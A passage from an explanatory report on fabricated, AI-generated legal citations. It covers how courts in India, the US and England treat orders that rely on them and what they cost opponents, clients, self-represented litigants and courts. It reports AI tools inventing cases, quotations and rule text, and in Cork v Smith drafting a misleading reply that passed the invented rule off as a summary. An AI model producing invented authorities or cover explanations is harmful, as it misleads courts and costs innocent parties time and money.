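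The Georgia Supreme Court came closer to the Indian rule in *Payne*. It vacated the order refusing Hannah Payne a new trial because the order contained many fictitious or misattributed citations, and it did not discuss whether genuine cases supported the refusal. Land complained that the false citations had distracted the justices from Payne's actual appeal, which they left undecided. The court did not say whether a single false citation would have been enough.

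A later Georgia case also leaves this question open. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided on June 10, 2026, the Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in an order that the plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted. But Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the order also ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted real cases and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. Those mistakes could justify reversal without any special rule for false authorities.

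California courts have adopted some of Mixon's reasoning but not automatic reversal. In the dispute over shared custody of a dog, the Court of Appeal described reliance on fake cases as "fundamentally incompatible with an informed exercise of discretion". But the court refused to consider the challenge, AALRR explains, because a party who could have objected in the trial court and did not has normally forfeited the point. Here, the losing side's own lawyer had put the false citation in the proposed order. The court left the ruling in place but, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions*, imposed a $5,000 sanction for the use of false authorities.

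Without the forfeiture rule, a losing lawyer whom the judge has asked to draft the order could insert a false case and save it as a ground for appeal. Nothing suggests that this happened in the California case. India's Supreme Court worded its rule without an exception for a party who helped to cause the problem or kept quiet about it.

The California Court of Appeal reversed in *H. C. v. Contreras*, where a mother wanted a protection order for her son. Her lawyer had objected in time, and the trial judge had adopted a serious misstatement of the statute along with the invented case. Tilhari would presumably also have reversed, because the judge had applied the wrong law. The tests lead to different results only when a false authority is cited for a correct statement of law, or when nobody can tell whether it affected the decision.

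English judges seem to have met false authorities mostly in the parties' papers, so they have rarely had to decide whether a judgment that relied on one can stand. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, an appeal succeeds if the lower court's decision was wrong, or if a serious irregularity made it unjust. A decision is not wrong merely because it cites an invented case for a correct rule of law, so the person appealing would have to show that the citation was a serious irregularity that made the decision unjust. In the extradition case, the prosecution had dropped its two invented authorities before the hearing, so Mr Justice Sweeting could decide the appeals on genuine law. The Law Gazette reports that he dismissed both.

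Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, a court reviewing a public body's decision must normally refuse to intervene if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the mistake, except in matters of exceptional public interest. Police Professional's *Westlaw criminal cases update* summarizes a case about a person's posts on race and policing, in which the decision-maker had not properly considered freedom of expression. The court intervened because guidance, training or no sanction at all were realistic alternatives to removal from office. An English court reviewing a penalty like Gadiya's would therefore have had to consider the diamonds and ask whether an official using genuine cases would very probably have imposed much the same penalty.

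### Decisions made in ignorance of the law

Common law courts have an older doctrine for decisions based on a mistaken understanding of the law. A decision is *per incuriam*, Latin for "through lack of care", if the judges overlooked a statute or a binding precedent and part of their reasoning is wrong as a result. In *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944), the English Court of Appeal held that it need not follow one of its own earlier decisions if that decision was *per incuriam*.

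This doctrine fits some false authorities well. The order in *Henry County Schools* ignored binding precedent, and if it had been an appellate decision, later judges would have had good reason not to follow it. But a judge who relies on an invented case has not necessarily overlooked a real one. The two invented extradition cases agreed with *Pilecki*, which is binding, so a judgment that relied on them would still have stated the law correctly. The doctrine does not fit the *CorMedix* opinion neatly either, because Judge Neals misdescribed three trial court decisions, none of which bound him.

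The doctrine affects whether later courts must follow a decision, but the parties remain bound by the result unless they appeal. A lower court in England also cannot use the doctrine to disregard a higher court's decision. If an appeals court relied on an invented case, trial judges would have to keep following the ruling until that court or a higher one corrected it, even if they knew the case was fake.

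### Integrity against delay

Fairness to the losing party is a better argument for the strict rule than the comparison with poison gas. A court gives reasons so that the loser can see why the case failed and challenge the reasoning. The loser cannot argue that an invented case differs from their own, because there are no facts to compare. Watkins made this point about the lawyer's briefs in *Shahid*, which had denied the opponent a proper chance to respond. The point is even stronger when a tribunal finds the false authority itself and the parties first see it in the ruling. A higher court may then reach the right result for better reasons, but the loser has had only one genuine decision and has one fewer chance to appeal.

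A new hearing, however, takes time. Singh's case had been running for at least two and a half years when the Supreme Court sent it back to the beginning and asked for a decision, preferably within two weeks. The order canceling Gadiya's penalty came almost 11 months after the penalty, and the two orders in *Payne* were nearly eight months apart. The delay can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. If the bank's affidavit is right, the bank lost its insolvency order because of the tribunal's own research. In *Shahid*, the husband's own lawyer had cited the false cases, so it was fairer for the husband to lose the order.

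An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between automatic cancellation and review for prejudice. Suppose 1,000 orders contain false authorities and 100 of them reached the wrong result. Automatic cancellation leads to 1,000 new hearings. If appeals courts instead look for prejudice, they might correctly identify 80 of the 100 wrong results and order new hearings only for those. Automatic cancellation then leads to 920 more hearings and corrects 20 more mistakes, or 46 additional hearings for each additional correction.

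More generally, if *w* is the share of orders with the wrong result and *k* is the share of those that appeals courts fail to identify, the number of additional hearings per additional correction is

(1 − *w*(1 − *k*)) / (*wk*).

Appeals courts might miss more wrong results when they have no transcript or the judge had wide discretion. If they missed 80 percent instead of 20 percent, the figure would fall from 46 to about 12. If half the orders were wrong and courts missed 20 percent of those, the figure would be six. This favors automatic cancellation where a higher court cannot reconstruct the decision, as in *Shahid*, and a prejudice test where it can look up the law. The example assumes that every new hearing reaches the right result. It also ignores any deterrent effect and the time that appeals courts spend looking for prejudice.

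Deterrence might decide the question, but there is little evidence of it yet. *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (Joshi, 2026) describes a customs order against Quanta Logistics that cited two nonexistent Supreme Court judgments. The commissioner issued it on August 11, 2026, 40 days after the Supreme Court announced zero tolerance. One order doesn't prove that the rule has failed, and the commissioner may not have heard of the rule. But a judge or official who believes the citations are real, as the trial judge in Andhra Pradesh did, has no reason to fear a penalty for fake ones. The rule can change that person's behavior only by publicizing the need to check.

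Cancellation also penalizes the parties more directly than the person who made the mistake. In *Gadiya*, the Court left any discipline to the official's appointing authority. In Singh's case, it directed the Bar Council to draw up disciplinary rules for lawyers but gave no similar direction about the tribunal's members, although the bank's affidavit attributed the false authorities to the tribunal.

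The Quanta case shows that the strict rule can work quickly. The company asked for copies of the two judgments, and the customs department failed to provide them. Quanta then cited *Gadiya* in the Bombay High Court, and the department agreed to withdraw the order and reconsider the matter. This took less than three months. Under a prejudice test, the two sides might have spent much longer arguing about whether the order was right anyway.

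Because the rule is so easy to use, it also gives losing parties a reason to search old orders for errors. A party with a paid database or an AI checker could look for a single bad citation without having any answer to the ruling's substance. Appeal deadlines would stop many of these attempts, but they may offer less protection if "no decision in the eyes of the law" means that the order was void from the start. Human citation errors add to the problem, because a wrong volume number in an old order can look like a hallucination. No court has reported a wave of such challenges, but the rule is only five months old.

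### Later decisions that relied on a canceled one

When a higher court cancels a decision, rulings in the same case that depended on it usually lose their effect too. The Indian Supreme Court canceled the appellate tribunal's ruling along with the original one, and in *Gadiya* it canceled the high court's ruling. Steps already taken under the order are harder to undo. If the order against Essel had never been a decision at all, the insolvency professional would have had no authority from the start. The Supreme Court did not go that far. It told the parties to keep things as they were on July 2, 2026, until the tribunal decided again, and gave no directions about what had already happened.

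Decisions in other cases do not automatically become invalid when a ruling they followed can no longer serve as a precedent. Suppose another tribunal had followed the appellate ruling of September 2025 on whether a guarantee survives a corporate restructuring. That tribunal's decision would still bind the parties to it unless one of them appealed, perhaps after the deadline. Federal courts in the United States can reopen a judgment under Rule 60(b)(5) if it was based on an earlier judgment that a court has since reversed or vacated. They generally do so when the later judgment depended on the earlier result, for example by enforcing it, and not when the judge merely cited the earlier case as precedent.

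It is also unclear how the Indian rule would apply to that later tribunal's decision. The tribunal would have accurately cited a real ruling before anyone knew that the ruling relied on six false authorities. A court could cancel the decision because hallucinated material had entered it indirectly, or it could ask whether the guarantee was valid under genuine law. No such case appears to have reached an Indian court. The answer would be simpler if the tribunal had copied any of the six citations, because its own decision would then contain false authorities too.

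## What it costs the opposing party and the client

Most known false authorities never get into a court order, often because the opposing party's lawyers find them first. That work costs money, and courts do not always order the person who cited the false cases to pay for it. The client whose own lawyer cited them can fare worse than the opposing party, and may lose the whole case.

### Proving that a case does not exist

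A chatbot can produce a false citation in seconds. Looking up a real case is fairly quick because the search ends when the case appears. A search for an invented case has no obvious end, since a blank result may only mean that the database is incomplete. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming injury claim, eight of the nine cases cited in one set of filings did not exist. Walmart's lawyers searched Westlaw, LexisNexis, the federal courts' PACER records system and Google to show that the cases were invented, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*.

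The opponent then has to ask the other side for an explanation or a copy of the authority, and tell the court. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal case, an opposing lawyer emailed Affable's lawyer a list of every error he had found. At least 13 of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them. The Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal recorded that defendants in another case asked for sanctions over three fabricated authorities and attached copies of decisions to their request.

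An illustrative example gives a rough idea of the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour receives a brief with 15 authorities, 11 of them false, roughly as in the *Shahid* appeal brief. If the lawyer needs 30 minutes for each false authority and 10 for each real one, checking the brief takes

11 × 30 + 4 × 10 = 370 minutes,

or a little over six hours, and costs about $1,850. An honest brief of the same length would take 150 minutes and cost $750.

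The person who filed the brief could have checked it in much less time, because a filer who can't find a case can leave it out without proving that it doesn't exist. If the filer gives up on each false case after five minutes, the whole check takes 95 minutes, about a quarter of the opponent's time.

Checking citations is only part of the opponent's bill. Charlotin records that in *Crespo v. Tesla*, a self-represented man in Florida cited two invented cases and one false quotation, and the court put Tesla's reasonable fees for dealing with them at $921. That is about $300 per error, compared with $150 per false authority in the example. In *Mattox v. Product Innovation Research*, a federal court in Oklahoma found 28 false or misleading citations in 11 filings. Charlotin gives a total of $28,495, including $6,000 in fines, which leaves about $22,500 for the opponents, or about $800 per citation.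 Lawyers in these cases had to write to the court and argue about sanctions as well as check the citations.

An objection can also produce more false citations to check. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' first brief cited two nonexistent cases and their second cited seven more, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). The defendants exposed the first two on the day the second brief arrived, but four weeks later the plaintiffs filed a third brief with another six. When the plaintiffs finally amended their papers, they deleted the false cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the plaintiff's lawyers found six fake cases in the defense's first brief. The defense blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, bringing the total to 23, according to the New York State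 Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

The opponent bears this cost even when the invented cases are cited for a correct statement of law. In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers asked for leniency because real decisions supported the points for which they had cited invented ones. The judge refused, in a passage that Charlotin quotes, because this "stroke of pure luck for these lawyers" did nothing to undo the waste.

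### What opponents recover

Courts can order the lawyer or litigant responsible to pay the opponent's legal fees, and opposing lawyers now ask them to. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) attributes the biggest awards to these requests. One such award came from Cook County, Illinois, at the end of 2025. Lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority had filed a post-trial brief that misrepresented the law in 14 places, which the judge considered blatant fabrications. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that the judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500, all to opposing counsel.

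| Case | Amount for opponents | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette* (Oregon, 2026) | $94,704 | 15 invented cases in three briefs, followed by what the judge called an attempted coverup |
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (Florida, 2025) | $85,568 | A lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning |
| Chicago Housing Authority (Illinois, 2025) | $59,500 | 14 misrepresentations in one brief |
| *Jackson Hospital* (Alabama, 2025) | More than $55,000 | The law firm paid before the hearing |
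| New York federal case (2026) | Nearly $39,000 | The lawyer had already lost the case as a sanction |
| *Whiting* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | $26,315 | Opponents' fees for three appeals |

The judge in *Couvrette* also fined the lead lawyer $15,500, payable to the court, charging $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations. He added the opponents' fees partly because a lawyer who knew the price of a fake case in advance might decide that skipping the research was worth it. The fees covered the arguments over both sanctions and summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). They come to about $4,100 for each false case or quotation counted in the fine. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", ABA Journal reports.

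Reported totals can overstate what an opponent receives. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* calls the *Whiting* total of $116,315 probably the largest yet. But $90,000 of it is penalties that two lawyers must pay to the court, $45,000 each, so the opponents get less than a quarter.

Legal AI Governance's *Jason M. Hatfield, P.A. v. Pirani* (2026) lists $1,578,172 in fees as the country's largest sanction for AI hallucinations, but most of that money probably paid for the lawsuit rather than for exposing the citations. Tony Pirani, an Arkansas lawyer, cited nonexistent cases in motions he drafted with ChatGPT and filed after losing at trial. Law Firm Newswire's *Federal Judge Orders Additional $1.6 Million in Fees in RICO Case* (2025), a press release for the winner, describes a racketeering suit with an earlier judgment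 of more than $11 million. Federal racketeering law gives successful plaintiffs their legal fees whether or not the other side cites fake cases.

Most opponents recover much less, if they recover anything. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill AI counted in October 2026, only 158 recorded a dollar figure. The median was $3,000, which mixes fines with fees. UIC Law Library found more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026 and highlighted four cases with attorney fees totaling more than $225,000.

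An award may also be hard to collect. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the New York lawyer gave the opposing lawyers "the runaround" when they tried to collect directly, so they had to return to the judge. In *Jackson Hospital*, a bankruptcy case, the firm Gordon Rees by contrast paid the lawyers for the hospital and its lender days before the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. Few solo practitioners could afford such a payment. The lender received the full fees it had requested and in return agreed not to seek more for the filings the firm had withdrawn, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025).

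### When opponents recover nothing

An opponent who fails to notice the false citations may get no fees. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued two property owners over wages and commissions and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, asked ChatGPT to "enhance" them and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He filed them without reading them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were false.

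The owners' lawyers had answered Noland's arguments and apparently learned about the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. The judges ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court. They awarded the owners nothing toward their legal fees because the owners had not alerted the court to the false citations or filed a statement of their fees. The owners did recover their ordinary appeal costs, which in California normally don't include lawyers' fees.

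The first reason is convincing if a fee award is meant to pay for exposing false citations, since the owners' lawyers did not expose any. It is weaker if the award is meant to pay for answering a frivolous appeal, because the court held that Noland's appeal was frivolous and the owners had paid lawyers to answer it. The court might have denied the request for the missing statement of fees alone, so *Noland* is not a clear ruling that lawyers must catch an opponent's false citations.

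Some lawyers already read the opinion that way. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) calls detection "a form of financial self-defense" and attributes the idea to the court, although the opinion does not contain it. ABA Journal reports that in the past year other courts have admonished lawyers who missed an opponent's fake citations, and that in at least two cases judges refused fees or other relief.

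There is a good argument for this, because lawyers should read the cases cited against them, and reporting a fake early saves everyone time. But if one brief in 20 contains false authorities, a lawyer who checks them all spends $14,250 on the 19 clean ones at the rates in the earlier example, and no court will order anyone to repay it. The extra cost is lower than that, since a competent lawyer would look up many of those cases anyway.

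Even lawyers who check may catch only some of the errors. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed several faulty citations in a motion by IBSpot.com and began drafting an order about them. The judge held the order back to see whether the opposing side would use false citations too. The opposing side did not, but its lawyers flagged only one nonexistent quotation.

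Opponents may also go unpaid because the person responsible has no money. The Supreme Court of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, dismissed an appeal by a self-represented man who kept citing invented cases after warnings. Charlotin notes that the court imposed no financial penalty because of his circumstances. An Alberta judge ignored a self-represented litigant's false authorities and ordered no costs. Other courts do order payment. In August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a self-represented husband and wife to pay their opponents' fees for the appeal, leaving the trial court to set the amount, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

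A litigant with free time and a chatbot can quickly run up an opponent's legal bills. In *Muhammad v. Gap*, a federal judge in Ohio worried that people who file AI-generated text without reading it could swamp the courts and force defendants to pay lawyers to sort through baseless papers. Ten briefs like the one in the example would cost $18,500 to check. Gap can afford that, but a tenant or a small shop might settle a bad claim to avoid the expense.

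### What happens to the client

A false citation takes up space that a real argument could have used, and the court may strike the whole brief because of it. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over US military contracts, found that more than 70 percent of the citations in Huffman Construction's reply brief were inaccurate. It struck the entire brief, including any sound arguments the company had made in it.

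In *Noland*, the client argued that the trial judge should have let her gather more evidence, but she forfeited that argument because her brief cited no legal authority for it. Real research might not have saved it, since the judge had given several independent reasons for refusing. Her main argument, that the judge had no power to consider a second request for summary judgment, was even weaker because the California Supreme Court had held the opposite in 2005. A lawyer who had read the real cases could have told her so before she pursued the appeal.

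The stakes can be much higher than unpaid commissions. In an Illinois appeal over the termination of parental rights, a lawyer cited eight nonexistent cases. The court made him give up the $6,925.62 he had received for the appeal and pay another $1,000, but taking a lawyer's money does not give the parent a properly argued appeal.

Some clients lose the whole case. In *Flycatcher*, Affable's lawyer kept filing unchecked AI text despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. One of his explanations to the court contained a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*. The National Law Review reports that the judge struck Affable's submissions and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense. In *Couvrette*, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, but he found that the client, Joanne Couvrette, shared responsibility with her lawyer and had probably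 used AI to draft the briefs herself.

The judges in *Noland* could have dismissed the appeal but chose not to, partly because nothing suggested that the client knew what her lawyer had done. This seems fairer than what happened to Affable, but it leaves the opponent to answer a brief full of invented law. A client who loses a case because their lawyer cited invented law can sue the lawyer for negligence, but to win damages, the client usually has to prove that the original case would have succeeded. That requires the legal research that the lawyer skipped.

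Clients in US federal courts have some protection against paying for their lawyer's mistakes. Rule 11 bars judges from imposing a financial sanction on a represented client because the lawyer made a legally baseless argument, so the plaintiffs in *Couvrette* owed none of the $110,204. English courts can make lawyers pay through wasted costs orders, as in the *Ayinde* case. Elsewhere the client sometimes pays. A Brazilian labor court fined a worker 5 percent of the value of the claim because the worker's lawyer had used AI to draft a document with three invented precedents. An Israeli court refused to award costs to the company Auto Test because its lawyer had committed the same kind of misconduct.

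A client may also lose their lawyer. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi case after both sides filed AI-generated errors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Both clients had to find and pay new lawyers, who would need time to learn the case. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* describes the case as a simple contract dispute, and by then the parties were arguing about legal fees. In September, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

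Many clients are not harmed. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits". In one case from May 2026, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion. A Massachusetts appeals court struck the passages of a brief that cited nonexistent cases and said the arguments would not have changed the result.

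### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves appear in about three fifths of the US entries in Charlotin's database, and they have no colleague or supervisor to catch a chatbot's mistake. In *Page v. Long*, a judge of the County Court in Melbourne wrote that generative AI "can be beguiling" when representing yourself seems overwhelming, and warned that it may damage a case rather than help it. The self-represented litigant in *Page* lost on the merits, so the invented case probably made little difference.

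The consequences for litigants range from a small payment to dismissal. Leonardo Crespo, who sued Tesla, admitted using AI, and the judge gave him credit for his candor, but he still had to apologize and pay $921. Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that an Ohio judge dismissed a disability claimant's case, imposed a $1,500 penalty and restricted future filings. The fabricated citations were only part of the reason, because the claimant had also repeatedly failed to appear. A Florida appeals court dismissed Carlos Gutierrez's appeals over what it called "phantom case law", as Charlotin records, and barred him from filing in related inheritance cases without a lawyer's signature. An order like that may end the dispute for someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

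Self-represented people also have to deal with false citations from the other side's lawyers. A determined person can catch them, as the plaintiff did in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The plaintiff, apparently representing himself, objected to quotations in a brief by a government lawyer named Renfer. Renfer had attributed one quotation to pages 295 and 296 of a 2018 appeals court decision that ends on page 295. The court confirmed that the words were not in the decision.

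Many people would not have noticed a false authority, because they lack a paid database or would not think to doubt a lawyer. There seems to be no documented case of a self-represented person losing because a lawyer's false authority went unchallenged, but such a case would rarely come to light, since the person best placed to complain would not know anything was wrong.

A self-represented person who finds the error may get nothing for the work, because American courts generally do not award attorney's fees to someone who has no attorney. A Canadian tribunal did compensate a self-represented party for their time in *AQ v. BW*, a dispute over an intimate image that BW had shared without consent. Neither side had a lawyer, and BW relied on an invented version of a statute. The tribunal awarded AQ $5,000 in damages and another $1,000 for time spent dealing with BW's irrelevant evidence. Similar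 awards for time spent on false citations would at least give people a reason to look for them.

Charlotin, who has read more of these cases than almost anyone, still thinks that AI has improved access to justice, and told Bloomberg Government that the benefit justifies the errors. The evidence for improved access is indirect. Some of the first-time filers in the University of Miami study may have had good claims that they could not have written up without AI. But more lawsuits do not necessarily mean more justice, and a defendant must pay to answer each one.

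ChatGPT's results in the Vals AI test are also encouraging, although Das and colleagues' findings suggest that a person with no legal training may get worse answers. But a person who can't afford a lawyer usually has to choose between a chatbot and no help at all. Someone who would otherwise have missed a deadline or filed nothing may well be better off with a tool that sometimes gets a citation wrong, if the court responds to the error with a warning rather than dismissing the case.

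## What it costs the courts and other litigants

Judges and their staff look up many of the cases that lawyers cite because they need to read the important ones before ruling. When a case is invented, they face the same open-ended search as the opposing party, and the search does not help them decide the dispute.

Nearly everything a court does after discovering a false authority is extra work. The judge orders the filer to explain, reads the answers and often holds a hearing. The judge then rules on sanctions and sometimes refers the lawyer to a disciplinary body. A federal judge acting under Rule 11 without a request from the opponent must give the filer a chance to explain before imposing a penalty. If a court has already relied on the false authority, as in *Payne*, it may have to decide the matter again. Many matters, however, end much sooner with only a warning.

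### *Cork v Smith*

In England, insolvency practitioners take charge of companies that are closing down or in financial trouble. When a practitioner changes firms, a court can transfer all their cases to someone else in a single order, called a block transfer. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, explains that judges almost always decide these applications on paper, between other work, with no time set aside for them.

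The large law firm Pinsent Masons applied for a block transfer on March 17, 2026, because a practitioner named Mark Smith was moving to a new firm. Its draft order would also have released Smith from liability. On March 20 the court office asked what power the court had to do this for a liquidator. The law on this point is unclear, so the court would have asked the question whether or not anyone had used AI.

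A junior solicitor at the firm asked an AI tool, which invented the text of a rule that gave the court exactly this power. Several of the tool's answers included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but apparently nobody did. Two more senior solicitors approved a letter that presented the text as rule 12.37(5), and the firm sent it on March 30. Mullen knew this part of the rules and was surprised to hear of such a clear power. The judge looked up the rule online and in a textbook, read the surrounding rules and searched the full set for phrases from the letter. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply.

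On April 14 the court office asked where the words had come from. The junior solicitor used AI again to draft a reply, which claimed that the text was a summary and "not intended as a direct quotation". Mullen found this impossible to accept, and on April 16 ordered the solicitors to explain themselves in witness statements. The firm produced three statements and 59 pages of AI chats. The hearing took place on May 18, and Mullen issued a 96-paragraph judgment four days later. By then the firm had reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs.

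Dealing with the invented rule itself had taken the court a search and an email. The second letter caused most of the work. Mullen wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologized, the court might only have had to make sure the firm covered its clients' costs.

The clients' new solicitors obtained the transfer on May 8, about three and a half weeks after the court's second question. Mullen considered the effect on the case modest, but wrote that the matter had already wasted "a good deal of court time". To avoid using more, Mullen did not investigate whether the junior solicitor had been in contempt of court, and left the regulator to examine the solicitor's honesty.

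### The City of Aberdeen case

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. The trial was due to start on March 23, 2026. On November 5, 2025, the city asked for summary judgment, which could have ended the case without a trial. When Judge Sharion Aycock read the briefs on this and a related request, she could not find six of the cases they cited, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. None of the lawyers had noticed the fake cases in either side's briefs. Aycock eventually removed the lawyers on both sides.

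The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), issued on December 10, required all four lawyers to come to court on January 6 with two copies of each missing case, ready to discuss any authority in any of their filings. Both sides then asked to file corrected briefs. One of the city's lawyers asked to appear by video or postpone the hearing because she had a conference in a New Jersey case that day. Judge Aycock moved the hearing to January 20 and asked for proof. She then checked the New Jersey court's records and found that it had postponed the conference two days before her December 10 order.

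After the hearing, Aycock froze the case and canceled the trial. According to the same court's *Sanctions Order* (2026), the false citations had left her unable to decide the request for summary judgment. In the 23-page order, dated June 8, she fined the four lawyers a total of $8,000, referred them for discipline and barred two of them from the district for two years. She gave the clients until August 7 to find new lawyers, and said she would dismiss Withers's case if he had not found one or chosen to represent himself by then.

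The court would have had to read the briefs, rule on summary judgment and perhaps hold a trial anyway. Seven months after the city's request, it had neither ruled nor held a trial, and it would have to return to both once the new lawyers had learned the case. The trial was delayed by at least four and a half months.

The false citations account for only part of that delay. More than four months passed between the January hearing and the ruling, and Aycock could have accepted the corrected briefs and let the lawyers stay on the case. She acknowledged that removing them might cause their clients hardship, but gave more weight to the seriousness of the misconduct.

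Her ruling also shows how courts can have to repeat the same work. The court had already sanctioned lawyers in two other AI cases that December. In March, two months after apologizing to Aycock, Withers's lead lawyer filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which had to go through the same process and sanctioned her in April.

### What judges say about the time

Judges often complain about the time that false citations take, but they rarely say how much. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who has one of the busiest dockets in the country in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her court has "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", let alone keeping up with the growing number of rulings about them, Bloomberg Government reports. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found five nonexistent cases in one motion and had to research how other courts punish the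 misuse of AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure. The Georgia justices made a similar complaint in *Payne*. In *LeTennier*, the New York State Bar Association reports, the appeals court warned that courts and opponents may spend "countless hours" separating fact from fiction.

No court appears to have published how many hours it spends on fabricated authorities or what those hours cost. But Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that Erin Lagesen, chief judge of the Oregon Court of Appeals, told judges and staff to record this time so that the public can have "an accounting of the resources consumed".

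The available surveys do not measure how much time courts spend dealing with invented authorities. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies, but they were studying how judges and their staff use AI themselves. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) draws on 17 interviews, nine with judges or other judicial officers. These interviews can show what worries judges, but 17 are far too few to estimate the average hours spent.

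The closest thing to a price for a court's time comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, where Michael Wilner was working for a fee. His time on the problem cost $26,100, or about $2,900 per faulty citation. Most judges are salaried, so nobody bills for their time. The $8,000 in fines in the City of Aberdeen case went to the court, but the money cannot replace the time Judge Aycock lost.

Charlotin's database has 524 US entries from 2025. If each took judges and staff 20 hours, the total would be 10,480 hours, about what five people work in a year. At 100 hours each, it would be about what 26 people work in a year. The hours per case are guesses, and the totals leave out false citations that judges noticed but ignored without writing about them. Still, the totals suggest that the direct burden is small for a country with thousands of courts, though it can be heavy for a judge handling a bad case.

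### How people in other cases pay

When a judge spends time on a fake case, other people's cases have to wait, and many courts have little time to spare. When Thomson Reuters (2025) surveyed state, county and municipal courts in the United States, 68 percent reported staff shortages, and 48 percent of court professionals said they did not have enough time to get their work done. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), the following year's survey, describes workloads as still rising while shortages grow in critical areas. Bloomberg Government also reports a shortage of federal judges. False authorities do more damage in courts that are already short of staff and time, though they did not cause those shortages.

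The mathematics of queues shows why. In the simplest model, the average time from the arrival of a matter to its completion is

*s* / (1 − *b*),

where *s* is the time the matter takes to decide and *b* is the share of the judge's time that is already taken up. Suppose the average matter takes five hours. If the judge is busy 90 percent of the time, it will be finished after 50 working hours on average. If extra work raises that share to 92 percent, the figure becomes 62.5 hours, so 2 percent more of the judge's time has made everyone wait 25 percent longer. For a judge who was busy only half the time, the same extra work would add about 4 percent.

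Real courts are more flexible than this, since judges can work late, put urgent cases first or spend less time on each one. So far the national figures show no general slowdown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing was about the same from 2023 to 2025 as before the pandemic, and cases with lawyers showed the same general pattern. False citations have delayed individual cases, such as the one in Aberdeen. It is reasonable to infer that they have also made people in other cases wait longer, but nobody has measured this.

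Invented citations also do indirect harm by reducing trust. A court that can't assume citations are genuine has to check those of careful lawyers too. In *Cork v Smith*, the two letters made Mullen doubt the rest of the firm's documents, including its client's witness statement. The judge ordered the client, who had done nothing wrong, to come to court and confirm the statement, and only later canceled the order. In Mississippi, Judge Wingate's staff now print out every case cited in his rulings, whoever cited it first.

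Checking everyone is expensive because most citations are real. If a brief has *n* citations, each takes *t* minutes to check, and a share *p* of all briefs contains a false authority, the court spends an average of

*n* × *t* / *p*

minutes for each bad brief it finds. Suppose that one brief in 100 is bad and that each has 15 citations. At one minute per citation, which is enough to see whether a case exists, the court spends 25 hours to find one bad brief. If it also spends ten minutes on each citation to see whether the case supports the point, this rises to more than 250 hours. A judge would have read some of those cases anyway, so not all of this is new work. Software could bring down the cost of the first check much more easily than that of the second.

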